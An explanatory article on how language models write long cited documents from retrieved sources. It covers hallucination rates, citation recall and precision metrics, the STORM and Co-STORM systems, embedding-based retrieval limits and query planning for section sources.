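# Long documents written by language models from retrieved sources: how text is tied to citations and where the support fails

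## What does it mean for a long document to be grounded in retrieved sources?

A large language model, a program that generates text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing, can produce a report, literature survey or encyclopedia article of several thousand words. Such a document is *grounded* when its statements rest on sources that readers can look up. The usual method is to search for material on the topic, give the model the most relevant parts, and instruct it to write from them and cite them. The resulting document has numbered references like those in a human-written article, but a cited page may not support the sentence that cites it, or may have played no part in how the model produced that sentence.

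### Model memory

A model can also write without sources. Training leaves a good deal of factual knowledge in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Model memory* is whatever the model can state from these parameters alone. Writing from memory works well on subjects covered heavily on the web. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, cite an error rate of about 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on one test of long answers without browsing.

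Language models do worse on obscure details. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, and they dated the dissertation 2002, 2005 and 2007, though it is from 2001. Researchers call such plausible inventions *hallucinations*.

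Part of the cause is statistical. In its first stage of training, a model learns to reproduce the distribution of its training text, but some facts follow no pattern it could learn. A person's birthday, for example, can't be inferred from their name. Kalai and colleagues show that any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or erroneous, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. They prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. For facts without a pattern, this implies a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen only once is an old statistical estimate of how much a sample has missed.

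Later training could in principle teach the model to answer "I don't know". But most benchmarks discourage this, because they award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score.

Models should therefore be least reliable on rare subjects, and the earlier studies reviewed in *PhantomBench* (2026) found that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely a model is to fabricate information about it. Bibliographic references are prone to such fabrication. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it from memory, without web search. Depending on the model, between 10.2% and 98.4% of the responses named papers that do not exist. Claude Opus 4.8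 had the lowest rate and declined about half the requests. The pooled rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%. Even when the paper was real and the response gave a working identifier, the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. The incorrect lists typically had the right first author but invented coauthors.

### Retrieval and embeddings

*Retrieval* means selecting documents or passages from a larger collection for a model to write from. A *passage* is a short stretch of a source document. The standard name for generating text this way, retrieval-augmented generation, comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The system in that paper had two memories, the parameters of the model that did the writing and an index of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. People could inspect the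 index, correct it or swap it for a newer edition without retraining the model.

The system searched the index by comparing *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A question about when a lighthouse opened should have an embedding similar to that of a passage about its first night of service, even if the two share few words. The system computed embeddings for the question and each passage, picked the passages that best matched the question, and gave them to the model along with the question.

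Fan and colleagues tested the same models with and without web search, using hard questions and instructions that demanded a citation for every factual claim. On questions about research papers, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode. The share of claims whose content the cited source did not support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5% for the Claude model and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced both, but the results show that search helps much more with ensuring that a cited paper exists than with ensuring that it contains what the sentence attributes to it. One reason was that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found.

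### Context windows and a short history

Retrieval also had to make the sources fit within the *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at one time. This limit is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and 4,000 tokens are roughly 3,000 English words.

The limit on input length shaped long-document systems from the start. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) used the WikiSum data set to train models to write Wikipedia text from references supplied with the topic. The search results for a typical article ran to about 49,000 words, but the models could handle at most 11,000 tokens. A word-matching formula therefore ranked the paragraphs by relevance to the title, and the model received only the highest-ranked ones. On a measure of overlap with the real Wikipedia text, one model scored 34.2 with ranked paragraphs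 and 4.0 with the first paragraphs in unranked order.

The 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues retrieved its own passages but produced short answers. Longer answers with citations reached the public in 2022 and 2023, through products such as Bing Chat and perplexity.ai. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check four of these early products and found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Context windows still limited how much source text a model could read. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) could fit three 100-word passages into models with a 2,000-token window and five into models with a 4,000-token window. On one of their question sets, the five best passages contained only 56.8% of the answers.

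*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced STORM, a system that starts with only a topic and produces a full article with citations. Before writing, STORM gathers a *reference pool*, meaning all the sources a system has collected for one document. The pool is usually too large for the model's context window, so STORM writes the article section by section and uses each section's headings to retrieve only the documents relevant to that section.

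Context windows have since grown much larger. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) covers tests with inputs of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Most of the models tested fabricated more at the longer lengths when asked about things that did not exist, which suggests that selecting sources is still worthwhile even when all of them would fit.

Starting in late 2024, Google, OpenAI and others released *deep research systems*, which use one or more models to search the web over many steps and write a long cited report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe the common design, in which some models compress the pages that a search returns, others write notes from the results, and an *orchestrator* directs the work and assembles the report. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial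 LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Google's product cited 113.1 web addresses per query and OpenAI's cited 41.2, while ordinary models with search cited between 3.0 and 24.3. Few readers will open a hundred links, and those who do need to know what they are checking for.

### Truth, support and source use

Suppose a report on an invented lighthouse contains the sentence "The lighthouse at Carrow Point opened in 1871" and cites a tourist leaflet. The leaflet gives that year, but the harbour board's records, which the system never retrieved, show that the lighthouse opened in 1874. The wrong date also appears on several old websites in the model's training data, so the model would have written 1871 even without the leaflet.

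A source *supports* a claim if a careful reader of that source alone would conclude that it states or entails the claim. The claim in this example is false, but the cited leaflet supports it. The model didn't use the leaflet, since it would have written the same thing without it. If the sentence said 1874 instead and kept the same citation, the claim would be true but the leaflet would no longer support it.

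Each question calls for different evidence. Support is the easiest to check because it requires only the sentence and the cited page. Checking truth may require looking well beyond that page. *Source use*, whether the source actually influenced what the model wrote, can't be reliably determined from the finished text. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate this with the question of Germany's capital. A model may take "Berlin" from a document and cite that document, or it may produce "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. The printed answer is the same in both cases. They call the second case *post-rationalization*, and they reserve the term *citation faithfulness* for citations that both support the statement and had a causal effect on it. Source use requires only the causal effect.

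A language model given retrieved sources can still draw on what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues found in 2020 that their system correctly answered 11.8% of questions for which no retrieved document contained the correct answer. This helps someone who only wants the answer, but it is less welcome in a document whose citations are supposed to show where each statement came from.

### Citation recall and citation precision

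The two standard measures of support are *citation recall* and *citation precision*. Recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited sources, taken together. Precision is the share of citations that help support the sentence they are attached to. A system needs both because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a response that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

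Gao and colleagues turned these ideas into an automatic procedure that uses a *judge model*, a language model that checks whether a source supports a claim. A sentence scores 1 for recall if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail the whole sentence, and 0 otherwise. The recall of the text is the average score of its sentences.

Precision works citation by citation and depends on a definition of irrelevance. A citation is irrelevant if two conditions both hold:

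- the cited passage does not support the sentence by itself, and
- the sentence's other citations still support it after one removes this citation.

A citation scores 1 for precision if its sentence scored 1 for recall and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence alone and the remaining citations still support the sentence without it. The recall requirement is needed because, if the full set of citations fails to support a sentence, the citations left after removing one normally fail too, so useless citations would not count as irrelevant. The metric does not penalize extra citations that each support the sentence alone, because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

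Here is an invented paragraph about the same lighthouse, with its citations in round brackets:

> The lighthouse at Carrow Point opened in 1871 (1). The granite tower is 31 metres tall (2)(3). An electric lamp replaced the oil lamp in 1928 (3)(4). A storm in 1903 smashed the lantern and killed the keeper (5). In short, the station has had an eventful history.

| Sentence | What the cited sources contain | Recall | Precision |
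|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | (1) gives 1871 | 1 | (1) scores 1 |
| Tower | (2) gives only the height, (3) only the granite | 1 | (2) and (3) score 1 |
| Lamp | (3) describes the change of lamp in 1928; (4) concerns the harbour wall | 1 | (3) scores 1, (4) scores 0 |
| Storm | (5) reports the smashed lantern and no death | 0 | (5) scores 0 |
| History | no citation | 0 | none to score |

Recall is 3 out of 5, or 60%, and precision is 4 out of 6, or 67%. The tower sentence makes two claims, one about height and one about material. Each source supports only one of them, so both citations are needed and both count. In the lamp sentence, source (4) adds no support, so that citation does not count. The opening sentence receives full credit even though its date is false.

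The irrelevance rule can wrongly mark a source that gives partial support as irrelevant, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the tower sentence also cited a second source that gives only the height. Neither height source supports the full sentence alone, and either can be removed because the other still supplies the height. The rule therefore marks both as irrelevant, even though the sentence needs one of them.

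Researchers also disagree about which sentences need a citation. This question comes up more often in long documents than in short answers because long documents contain more transitions and summaries. Gao and colleagues counted every sentence because they found that nearly all the sentences in their models' answers conveyed information. Liu and colleagues exempted only such things as questions to the user and a system's remarks about itself, so even "The Pope is Catholic" needs a source. Later work exempts more sentences. Hirsch and colleagues, for example, first decide whether each sentence needs a citation and discard those that don't. Discarding the sentence about an eventful history raises the lighthouse paragraph's recall to 3 out of 4, or 75%.

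In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) keep such sentences and give them a full point, and give half a point for partial support. Under their rules, the storm sentence scores 0.5, the closing summary scores 1, and recall is 90%. They also count a citation as relevant if it supports any key point of the sentence, so source (5) counts and precision rises to 5 out of 6, or 83%.

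## How does a system turn a topic into a cited article, from start to finish?

STORM, a Stanford system that starts with only a topic, is a convenient example of the whole process because Shao and colleagues published its prompts, settings and error analysis. It dates from 2024 and ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its scores are outdated, but later systems have kept much of the order in which it works.

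Earlier programs for writing Wikipedia articles usually started with references or an outline already provided. STORM collects a pool of references and plans an outline itself in a pre-writing stage, then turns them into an article in a writing stage. The paper includes a complete STORM article about Taylor Hawkins, the drummer of the rock band Foo Fighters, who died in 2022. The article shows the results of several of the steps.

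### Collecting sources by asking questions

STORM needs good questions to search with, because a search for only the topic's name, such as "Taylor Hawkins", would miss a lot. Shao and colleagues found that a model without further guidance mostly asks basic what, when and where questions, so they give it a *perspective*, or angle on the topic. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, an event planner would ask about transport and the budget, while a layperson would ask for general information.

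STORM draws its perspectives from existing articles. It prompts the model for a list of closely related topics and downloads the tables of contents of their Wikipedia pages. For Hawkins, the related topics might be other rock musicians. The model uses the tables of contents to propose imaginary Wikipedia editors, each with a different focus. STORM keeps up to five of them and adds one more to cover the basic facts.

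Each imaginary editor then has a simulated conversation with a topic expert, and language models play both parts. One round works like this:

1. The model receives the topic, the perspective and the conversation so far, and writes one new question.
2. The model breaks the question into search queries, which STORM sends to a search engine (You.com in the experiments).
3. A rule-based filter discards sources that are untrustworthy under Wikipedia's guideline.
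4. The model writes the expert's answer from the remaining sources, and STORM adds those sources to the reference pool.

Each follow-up question can build on the previous answer. A conversation ends after five rounds, or sooner if the editor has nothing left to ask. Six conversations contain at most 30 questions, according to the instructions Stanford OVAL, the research group behind the code, published for repeating the experiments.

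The average pool contained 99.83 different sources. The average fell to 54.36 when Shao and colleagues removed the perspectives but kept the number of questions the same, and to 39.56 when they had the model write all its questions at once, without reading any answers.

### From outline to finished article

STORM plans the article in two passes. The model first drafts an outline from memory, with only the topic as input. It then revises the outline using the conversations.

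Neither pass checks that the pool contains material for every heading. *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an outline that has a "Controversies" section although none of the collected documents covers any. The model then has to write the section without evidence. Useful documents also go unused when they match no heading.

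STORM selects documents for each section by similarity, which is one of several ways to choose sources. It uses Sentence-BERT, a model that computes embeddings of short texts, to compare the section's title and subheadings with the collected documents, and takes the most similar ones. GPT-4 then writes the section from those documents, adding numbered citations as it goes. In the Hawkins article, the section on musical style cites four sources, none of which appears in the section on Hawkins's legacy.

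STORM writes the sections in parallel, which saves time, but the model writes each one without access to the rest of the article, so sections can contradict each other. In the Hawkins article, one section dates the founding of a side project, the Coattail Riders, to 2005 and another dates it to 2004, and both dates have citations.

Repetition is the more common result, so STORM joins the sections and prompts the model to delete repeated information. The model also writes a summary of the whole article, which becomes the lead section. The Hawkins article still repeats information after the deletion step, with three passages naming Brian May and Roger Taylor of Queen as guests on the Coattail Riders' albums.

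### Tests on recent Wikipedia topics

A model that has already read the Wikipedia article on a topic could reproduce it from memory. To reduce this risk, Shao and colleagues built a dataset called FreshWiki from pages created or heavily edited after the models' training data ended. They took the 100 most-edited English pages of each month from February 2022 to September 2023 and kept those with a predicted quality grade of B or higher, which about 3% of Wikipedia pages reach. For the experiments, they randomly chose 100 topics whose human-written articles had at most 3,000 words, and they excluded the real article from the search results. Using recent pages works better for new events than for someone like Hawkins, whose career was mostly public knowledge before 2022.

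The STORM paper compares STORM with three simpler methods, all using the same language models. *Direct generation* writes the outline and article from the model's memory. *Plain retrieval* searches for the topic and writes from the results. *Outline-driven retrieval* starts with the same search, then searches for each section title and writes the article section by section.

| Method | Word overlap with the human article (ROUGE-1) | Share of its named entities included (%) | Organization (1–5) | Coverage (1–5) |
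|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 25.62 | 5.08 | 4.60 | 4.16 |
| Plain retrieval | 28.52 | 7.57 | 4.22 | 4.08 |
| Outline-driven retrieval | 44.26 | 12.57 | 4.79 | 4.70 |
| STORM | 45.82 | 14.10 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| STORM without the outline stage | 26.77 | 7.39 | 4.87 | 4.37 |

The last two columns come from Prometheus, a language model trained to grade text. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that it may overrate machine writing. It also received at most 2,000 words of each article.

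Outline-driven retrieval improves on plain retrieval by far more than any other step in the table. STORM's elaborate research adds only about a point and a half of word overlap beyond that. Removing the outline stage lowers word overlap by 19 points and nearly halves the share of named entities. Shao and colleagues describe this as a significant loss on every metric, but the organization score rises slightly, from 4.82 to 4.87.

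Without an outline, the model writes the entire article in one go from the conversations, so the experiment also removes the separate selection of documents for each section. The 19 points are therefore the combined value of planning, selecting documents and writing by section.

They tested the research steps by looking at outlines alone. Their main measure, *heading soft recall*, estimates how much of the human outline the generated one covers without requiring the same wording. Each heading in a list counts as 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all the headings in the list, including itself. Two headings with the same meaning thus count as half a heading each. The size of a list A, written |A|, is the sum of these counts. If G is the list of human headings and P the list of generated ones, then

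soft recall = (|G| + |P| − |G ∪ P|) / |G|

where G ∪ P is the two lists combined. If P repeats G exactly, combining them adds nothing and the recall is 100%.

With GPT-4 writing the outlines, STORM scored 92.73%. Removing the perspectives lowered the score only to 92.39%, while replacing the conversations with a batch of questions lowered it to 88.75%. Reading each answer before asking the next question therefore seems to help more than using perspectives. But GPT-4 scored 87.66% from memory alone, which leaves little room for any method to score much higher. The weaker GPT-3.5 scored lower with unsorted search results (73.59%) than with none (80.23%).

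None of these experiments tests the deletion step separately. The scores come from articles that had already gone through it, so they can't show whether deletion removed useful text or separated claims from their citations.

### Citation scores and unsupported sentences

STORM's articles had a citation recall of 84.83% and a citation precision of 85.18%. The judge was Mistral 7B-Instruct, a small open model much less capable than the GPT-4 that wrote the articles. Shao and colleagues gave no citation scores for the simpler methods, so we can't tell from these figures whether better research leads to better support.

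One of them also read every sentence that the judge had marked as unsupported in ten randomly chosen articles. Some were false alarms, either because the software had split a sentence in the wrong place, for instance at the full stop in "No.12847", or because the source did support the sentence. Others had no citation. The remaining errors were of three kinds.

The most common error was *improper inferential linking*, in which the model connects things that its sources don't connect. An article about Lahaina, Hawaii, described religion as the most important aspect of life there throughout its history. The cited source discusses religion in Hawaiian life but doesn't mention Lahaina.

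In *inaccurate paraphrasing*, the system uses the right source but changes its meaning. For example, an article about the 2022 explosion on the Crimean Bridge gave June 2020 as the bridge's completion date. According to the source, the bridge opened to freight trains that month, and a scheduled passenger train had already crossed it in December 2019.

The third kind was *citing irrelevant sources*. An article about LK-99, a material that researchers had announced as a room-temperature superconductor, compared its performance with the graphics of the video game *Battlefield 2042* and cited a guide to the best settings for the game.

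All three examples cite real pages, so checking that the links work would not catch the errors. A quick look at the source would also miss the first two, because the source discusses the right subject. In a summary of the project, Shao and colleagues conclude that weak connections and irrelevant material were the main difficulty, more than the invented facts that most discussion of hallucination is about.

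### What Wikipedia editors thought

Ten experienced Wikipedia editors, each with at least 500 edits and more than a year on the site, compared STORM with outline-driven retrieval. Two editors rated each of 20 pairs of articles on a scale from 1 to 7, and STORM won 26 of the 40 comparisons.

Organization improved the most, from an average of 3.25 to 4.00 (p = 0.005), and the share of articles with a rating of at least 4 rose from 45% to 70%. No other difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The average ratings for interest and coverage each rose by about 0.4, with p-values of about 0.08.

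Verifiability didn't improve, averaging 3.85 for the simpler method and 3.80 for STORM. The editors applied Wikipedia's standard, which requires articles to be verifiable and contain no original research. That is stricter than citation recall, because a sentence can combine two cited facts into a conclusion that neither source draws.

The editors' ratings agreed only weakly, scoring between 0.22 and 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was lowest on organization. Because the study covered only 20 topics, it is better evidence of which problems occur than of how frequent they are.

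The editors' comments are more informative than their ratings. Shao and colleagues found that when an editor preferred the simpler method and the ratings agreed, STORM had the lower verifiability score in more than half of the cases. The cause was usually an unverifiable connection, either between two facts in the reference pool or between a fact and the topic. A larger pool gives the model more facts to connect, so the research that made the articles broader may also have made this error more likely.

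Editors commented on unrelated material 11 times. An article about the 2022 final of the Australian Football League had a long digression about the band KISS. One editor objected to connections to climate change in an article about Typhoon Hinnamnor, because a source must make such connections explicitly.

The most frequent complaint, with 12 mentions from seven of the ten editors, was emotional or biased language. The Lahaina article used the word "significant" 17 times. Shao and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the source web pages, many of which are promotional. In an article about the film *Gehraiyaan*, a sentence praised a festival for showing the power of stories. The sentence would have passed a citation check because the source contained the praise. An editor acknowledged that it did, but thought the sentence read like promotion when Wikipedia stated it as fact.

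All ten editors nevertheless agreed that STORM could help them research and plan an article, and eight thought it would help them edit an article on a new topic. Later, in March 2026, English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content, except to copyedit their own text or translate articles from other editions.

### Co-STORM and the state of the project

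The same group's next system, Co-STORM, lets the user take part in the research. It was introduced in *Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024). Several simulated experts discuss the topic while the user watches or joins in. Because the experts tend to keep elaborating on the same point, a simulated moderator asks a new question after two expert turns in a row that only give answers or further details.

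The moderator's questions come from sources that the system has retrieved but not yet cited. Co-STORM ranks each piece of information by

cos(i, t)^α × (1 − cos(i, q))^(1−α)

where i, t and q are the embeddings of the information, the topic and the question that led to it, cos is a measure of similarity, and α is set to 0.5. The score is highest for information that is close to the topic but far from the question, in other words for relevant things that nobody asked about.

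Co-STORM also changes how sections get their sources. As the discussion proceeds, it files each piece of information in a *mind map*, a tree of concepts. When a concept holds more than ten pieces, the model divides it into subtopics, and the system later deletes any concept that has no information attached. The system then uses the tree as the report's outline and writes each section from the material filed there. Deleting the empty concepts should prevent the empty "Controversies" section.

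Jiang and colleagues tested Co-STORM on 100 topics that users had entered on the STORM website, together with each user's goal. A grading model gave its reports 3.77 out of 5 for depth, against 3.43 for STORM with follow-up questions. Removing the moderator lowered Co-STORM's score to 3.41, while using a single expert left it unchanged. In a study with 20 volunteers, 19 of whom gave usable data, 70% of the ten who compared Co-STORM with a search engine preferred it, as did 78% of the nine who compared it with a chatbot that retrieves sources. The main tests don't measure whether the citations support the reports.

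The code for both systems is public. Shao and Jiang's *STORM* (2024), the documentation for the released software, reports that more than 70,000 people had tried the online version and says the system's articles need many edits before publication. Duplicate removal is optional in this software. The project now appears dormant. As of May 2026, the code had last changed on 30 September 2025, according to Beam's *Is stanford-oval/storm still actively maintained* (2026), a page from a service that tracks open-source projects.

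### What later systems keep and change

Researchers still use STORM for comparison. Yu and colleagues reran it on FreshWiki with GPT-4o as the writer and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the judge. They also built WikiStart, a set of short Wikipedia articles that editors had marked as needing expansion, because these topics have less material online. Their simpler baseline searches by section title, much like outline-driven retrieval, and adds citations after writing.

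| System | Recall, FreshWiki (%) | Precision, FreshWiki (%) | Recall, WikiStart (%) | Precision, WikiStart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler baseline | 82.29 | 70.92 | 72.66 | 63.22 |
| STORM | 77.49 | 75.71 | 67.72 | 66.50 |
| MOG, the new system | 85.07 | 80.05 | 82.14 | 76.57 |

STORM's recall on FreshWiki was about seven points lower than in 2024, even though GPT-4o was a newer model. The writing model and the judge had both changed, and either could explain the drop, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The comparison within the table is more useful, and it shows lower recall for STORM than for the simpler baseline on both datasets. The systems' different search services may have contributed, but these results provide no evidence that simulated conversations improve citation recall.

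MOG keeps the outline and the section-by-section writing but changes the steps before and after them. It extracts short factual statements from the web pages, groups similar ones, and builds the outline from summaries of the groups. It assigns each statement to exactly one section, which reduces repetition at the planning stage. Because the statements are short, the model can draw on up to 100 sources in the space five take up in STORM. MOG adds citations after writing, by matching each sentence to the statements it best fits. On the less documented topics, its recall falls by about three points, compared with about ten for STORM.

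Other designs drop the outline. The system introduced in *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) searches over several rounds, uses a language model to discard irrelevant papers and rank the rest, and writes the text from what remains. *DeepScholar-Bench* compares it with other systems, including STORM, at writing the related-work sections of 63 recent research papers, with a single repository of papers as the only source. When both systems used the same open model, Llama 4 Scout, 67.4% of this system's citations supported at least one claim in their sentence, compared with 23.8% of STORM's.

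STORM was built for a different task, and its sources were also much less relevant, scoring 0.218 out of 1 against 0.436. Finding better papers and filtering out bad ones could therefore explain much of the gap. The deep research systems of 2026 go further in dividing the work among several models.

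## How does each section get its sources?

A reference pool may hold a hundred documents or more, and most of them have little to do with any one section, so the system has to choose which ones to give the model for each section. The usual method is to search again with the section's heading or description as the query. STORM and many later systems do this, though several now choose a section's sources while planning the outline.

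### Retrieval by similarity

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Cut the sources into passages.
2. Compute an embedding for each passage and store it.
3. Compute an embedding for the section's heading or description, using the same embedding model.
4. Score each passage by how similar its embedding is to that of the heading.
5. Give the writing model the *k* passages with the highest scores.

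The usual score is *cosine similarity*, which Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2025), in *SurveyGen*, use to compare a survey's topic with the abstracts of research papers. For a query embedding q and a passage embedding d, it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives q · d. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

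Suppose a report on a fictional lighthouse at Carrow Point has a section headed "The change from oil to electric light", which needs the year of the change. The embeddings in this example have two numbers each, instead of the hundreds or thousands in real ones. The heading's embedding is (4, 3), which has length 5.

| Passage | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Most lighthouses on this coast changed from oil to electric light early in the century." | (12, 5) | 63 / (5 × 13) = 0.97 |
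| B. "The museum at Carrow Point displays the old oil lamp beside its electric successor." | (3, 4) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| C. "Minutes, May 1928: generator now running at Carrow Point, paraffin deliveries to stop." | (5, 12) | 56 / (5 × 13) = 0.86 |

If k is 2, the system drops passage C, the only one with the date. The model receives two passages on the right subject and has to leave the year out or supply it from memory. If it writes "1928" and cites passage B, the citation will look correct to anyone who only glances at the passage. Setting k to 3 would solve the problem here, but a real pool may contain dozens of passages like A and B.

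Some systems add a *reranking* step, in which a slower model reads the query together with each passage on a shortlist and reorders the list. An embedding model processes each passage without the query, whereas a reranker can compare the two directly. The reranker must run once for every pair of query and passage, which is too slow for a whole collection. It also can't recover a passage that missed the shortlist. Even if passage C made the shortlist, a reranker might not rank it above the others, because the heading doesn't mention a year.

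### Why similarity is not support

Embedding similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, but whether a passage supports a claim depends on what the passage says about it. Two passages that give different opening dates for a lighthouse would probably have almost the same embedding, though at most one of them supports the date in the report.

Conversely, an essential source can look unrelated to the topic. Bao and colleagues give the example of a survey of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The 1986 paper on backpropagation, the algorithm behind that training, may score low because its title and abstract don't mention "deep learning". Their system therefore adds any paper that at least two of the retrieved papers cite. It then reranks the enlarged set by relevance, academic impact and variety.

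Embeddings also have a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a collection of n documents from which a system returns k. They ask how many numbers an embedding needs, its *dimension* d, if every possible set of k documents is to be the top result for some query. All embeddings have length 1, and every document in the set must outscore every document outside it by at least 2γ. They prove that this requires

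C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof rests on the fact that two queries with different top results must have embeddings at least 2γ apart. One can therefore draw a ball of radius γ around each query's embedding without any overlap, and all these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing the volumes gives the limit.

With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, an embedding needs at least 425 dimensions to be able to return any set of 100 documents out of a million, and at least 3,296 to return any set of 1,000. Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

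These are minimums, and real systems need more. In a best-case test, Weller and colleagues used no text and adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the correct answers. They needed more than 18 dimensions to return every possible pair from 100 documents, although the theorem's minimum is 4. They also built LIMIT, a data set with documents such as "Jon likes apples" and questions such as "Who likes apples?". The task is trivial for a person, but the best embedding models they tested failed at it.

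The theorem's limit matters most for queries that join documents on unrelated subjects, such as a request for everything that is either X or Y. A section comparing two separate literatures may need such a combination. The theorem does not predict how often an ordinary section heading will miss a source, because a report needs only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of documents. Weller and colleagues suggest alternatives, including *cross-encoders*, models that read the query and document together, as rerankers do.

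### Better queries

A system can also search with questions written by a model instead of section headings. A heading such as "Early life" is a poor query because it mentions none of the facts the section needs. In *Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation* (Godbole, Monath and colleagues, 2024), the system first searches for the subject's name, and the model uses the results to outline the paragraphs. The model then writes questions for each paragraph, and the system uses them for a second search.

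They tested this on short biographies and event summaries of roughly 100 words. For each sentence, a judge model checked whether at least one retrieved passage supported it. The texts weren't required to include citations, so this measures whether support was available, and citation recall could be lower. The table shows the share of texts in which every sentence had support, for the larger of two Google models, both long superseded.

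| Subject | One search (%) | One search, twice the results (%) | Planned questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with Wikipedia pages | 68.67 | 67.53 | 88.27 |
| People with Wikipedia pages | 63.79 | 58.65 | 76.54 |
| Researchers, mostly without pages | 62.26 | 63.21 | 85.22 |
| News from after the model's training | 67.31 | 63.46 | 87.18 |

The share of sentences with support rose from 87–88% with one search to 94–97% with planned questions. Doubling the number of search results lowered the score on three of the four subjects, so more text alone doesn't explain the gain. The gain depended on the outline. When the model wrote questions directly from the first results, without outlining paragraphs, only 68.59% of the news summaries had full support, about the same as with one search.

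Some planned questions have no answer in the sources. In one version of the system, a separate model tries to answer each question. When Godbole and colleagues deleted the questions it couldn't answer, 76.92% of the news summaries were fully supported. When they kept those questions, with an instruction to skip them for lack of information, the figure was 82.69%. For the lighthouse section, keeping the question would mean telling the model that no source gives the year.

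*Deep-Reporter* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes illustrated reports, works from a more detailed plan that gives each section a description and a checklist of facts and arguments to cover. A model writes search queries from these, and a second model discards results that don't fit the section. Ye and colleagues compared the retrieved text with evidence that experts had approved for each report. The figures below are for the open model Qwen3-32B, and the last column is the product of the first two.

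| Stage | Text passages per report | Share matching approved evidence (%) | Matching passages, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 54.7 | 35.0 | 19 |
| Deep-Reporter, before filtering | 106.0 | 29.2 | 31 |
| Deep-Reporter, after filtering | 51.5 | 45.4 | 23 |

The written queries found more useful passages than plain retrieval, but also even more useless ones. Some of this difference comes from searching deeper, because plain retrieval took only the top ten passages per section, while Deep-Reporter took the top twenty for every query. The filter then removed most of the useless passages and about a quarter of the useful ones, and took about 70% of the system's running time.

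Some documents must cover specific points. *CA-RAG* (Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan, 2026) studied data-sharing agreements, the contracts under which organizations exchange personal or financial data. A plain search for a section on transfers to third parties returns general passages about sharing data, but the agreement also has to say how long the recipient may keep the data and what happens after a security breach. CA-RAG therefore adds such requirements to the query, taking them from a structured list of what agreements contain and a database of obligations extracted from policy documents.

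When each section received six passages, the share of relevant ones rose from 52.7% to 56.9%, and the share of known relevant passages that the search found rose from 54.0% to 59.5%. These gains were modest and did not carry over to every field. For financial agreements, CA-RAG retrieved less direct evidence for the mandatory clauses than plain retrieval. A longer query moves the search towards the terms it adds, which may not appear in the missing evidence.

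Kumar and colleagues also tried giving the requirements to the writing model but not to the search. The agreements then covered 78.7% of the expected clauses, compared with 77.8% for CA-RAG and 75.9% for plain retrieval. A model can evidently include a clause because it was told to, even without a source for it.

### Literature surveys

Research surveys are a harder test because they cite far more sources. AutoSurvey (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes computer science surveys from a collection of 530,000 papers. It first retrieves 1,200 papers on the topic and plans an outline from their abstracts, with a title and short description for each subsection. It then uses the descriptions to search the full collection again, retrieves 60 papers for each subsection, and gives the model up to the first 1,500 tokens of each paper.

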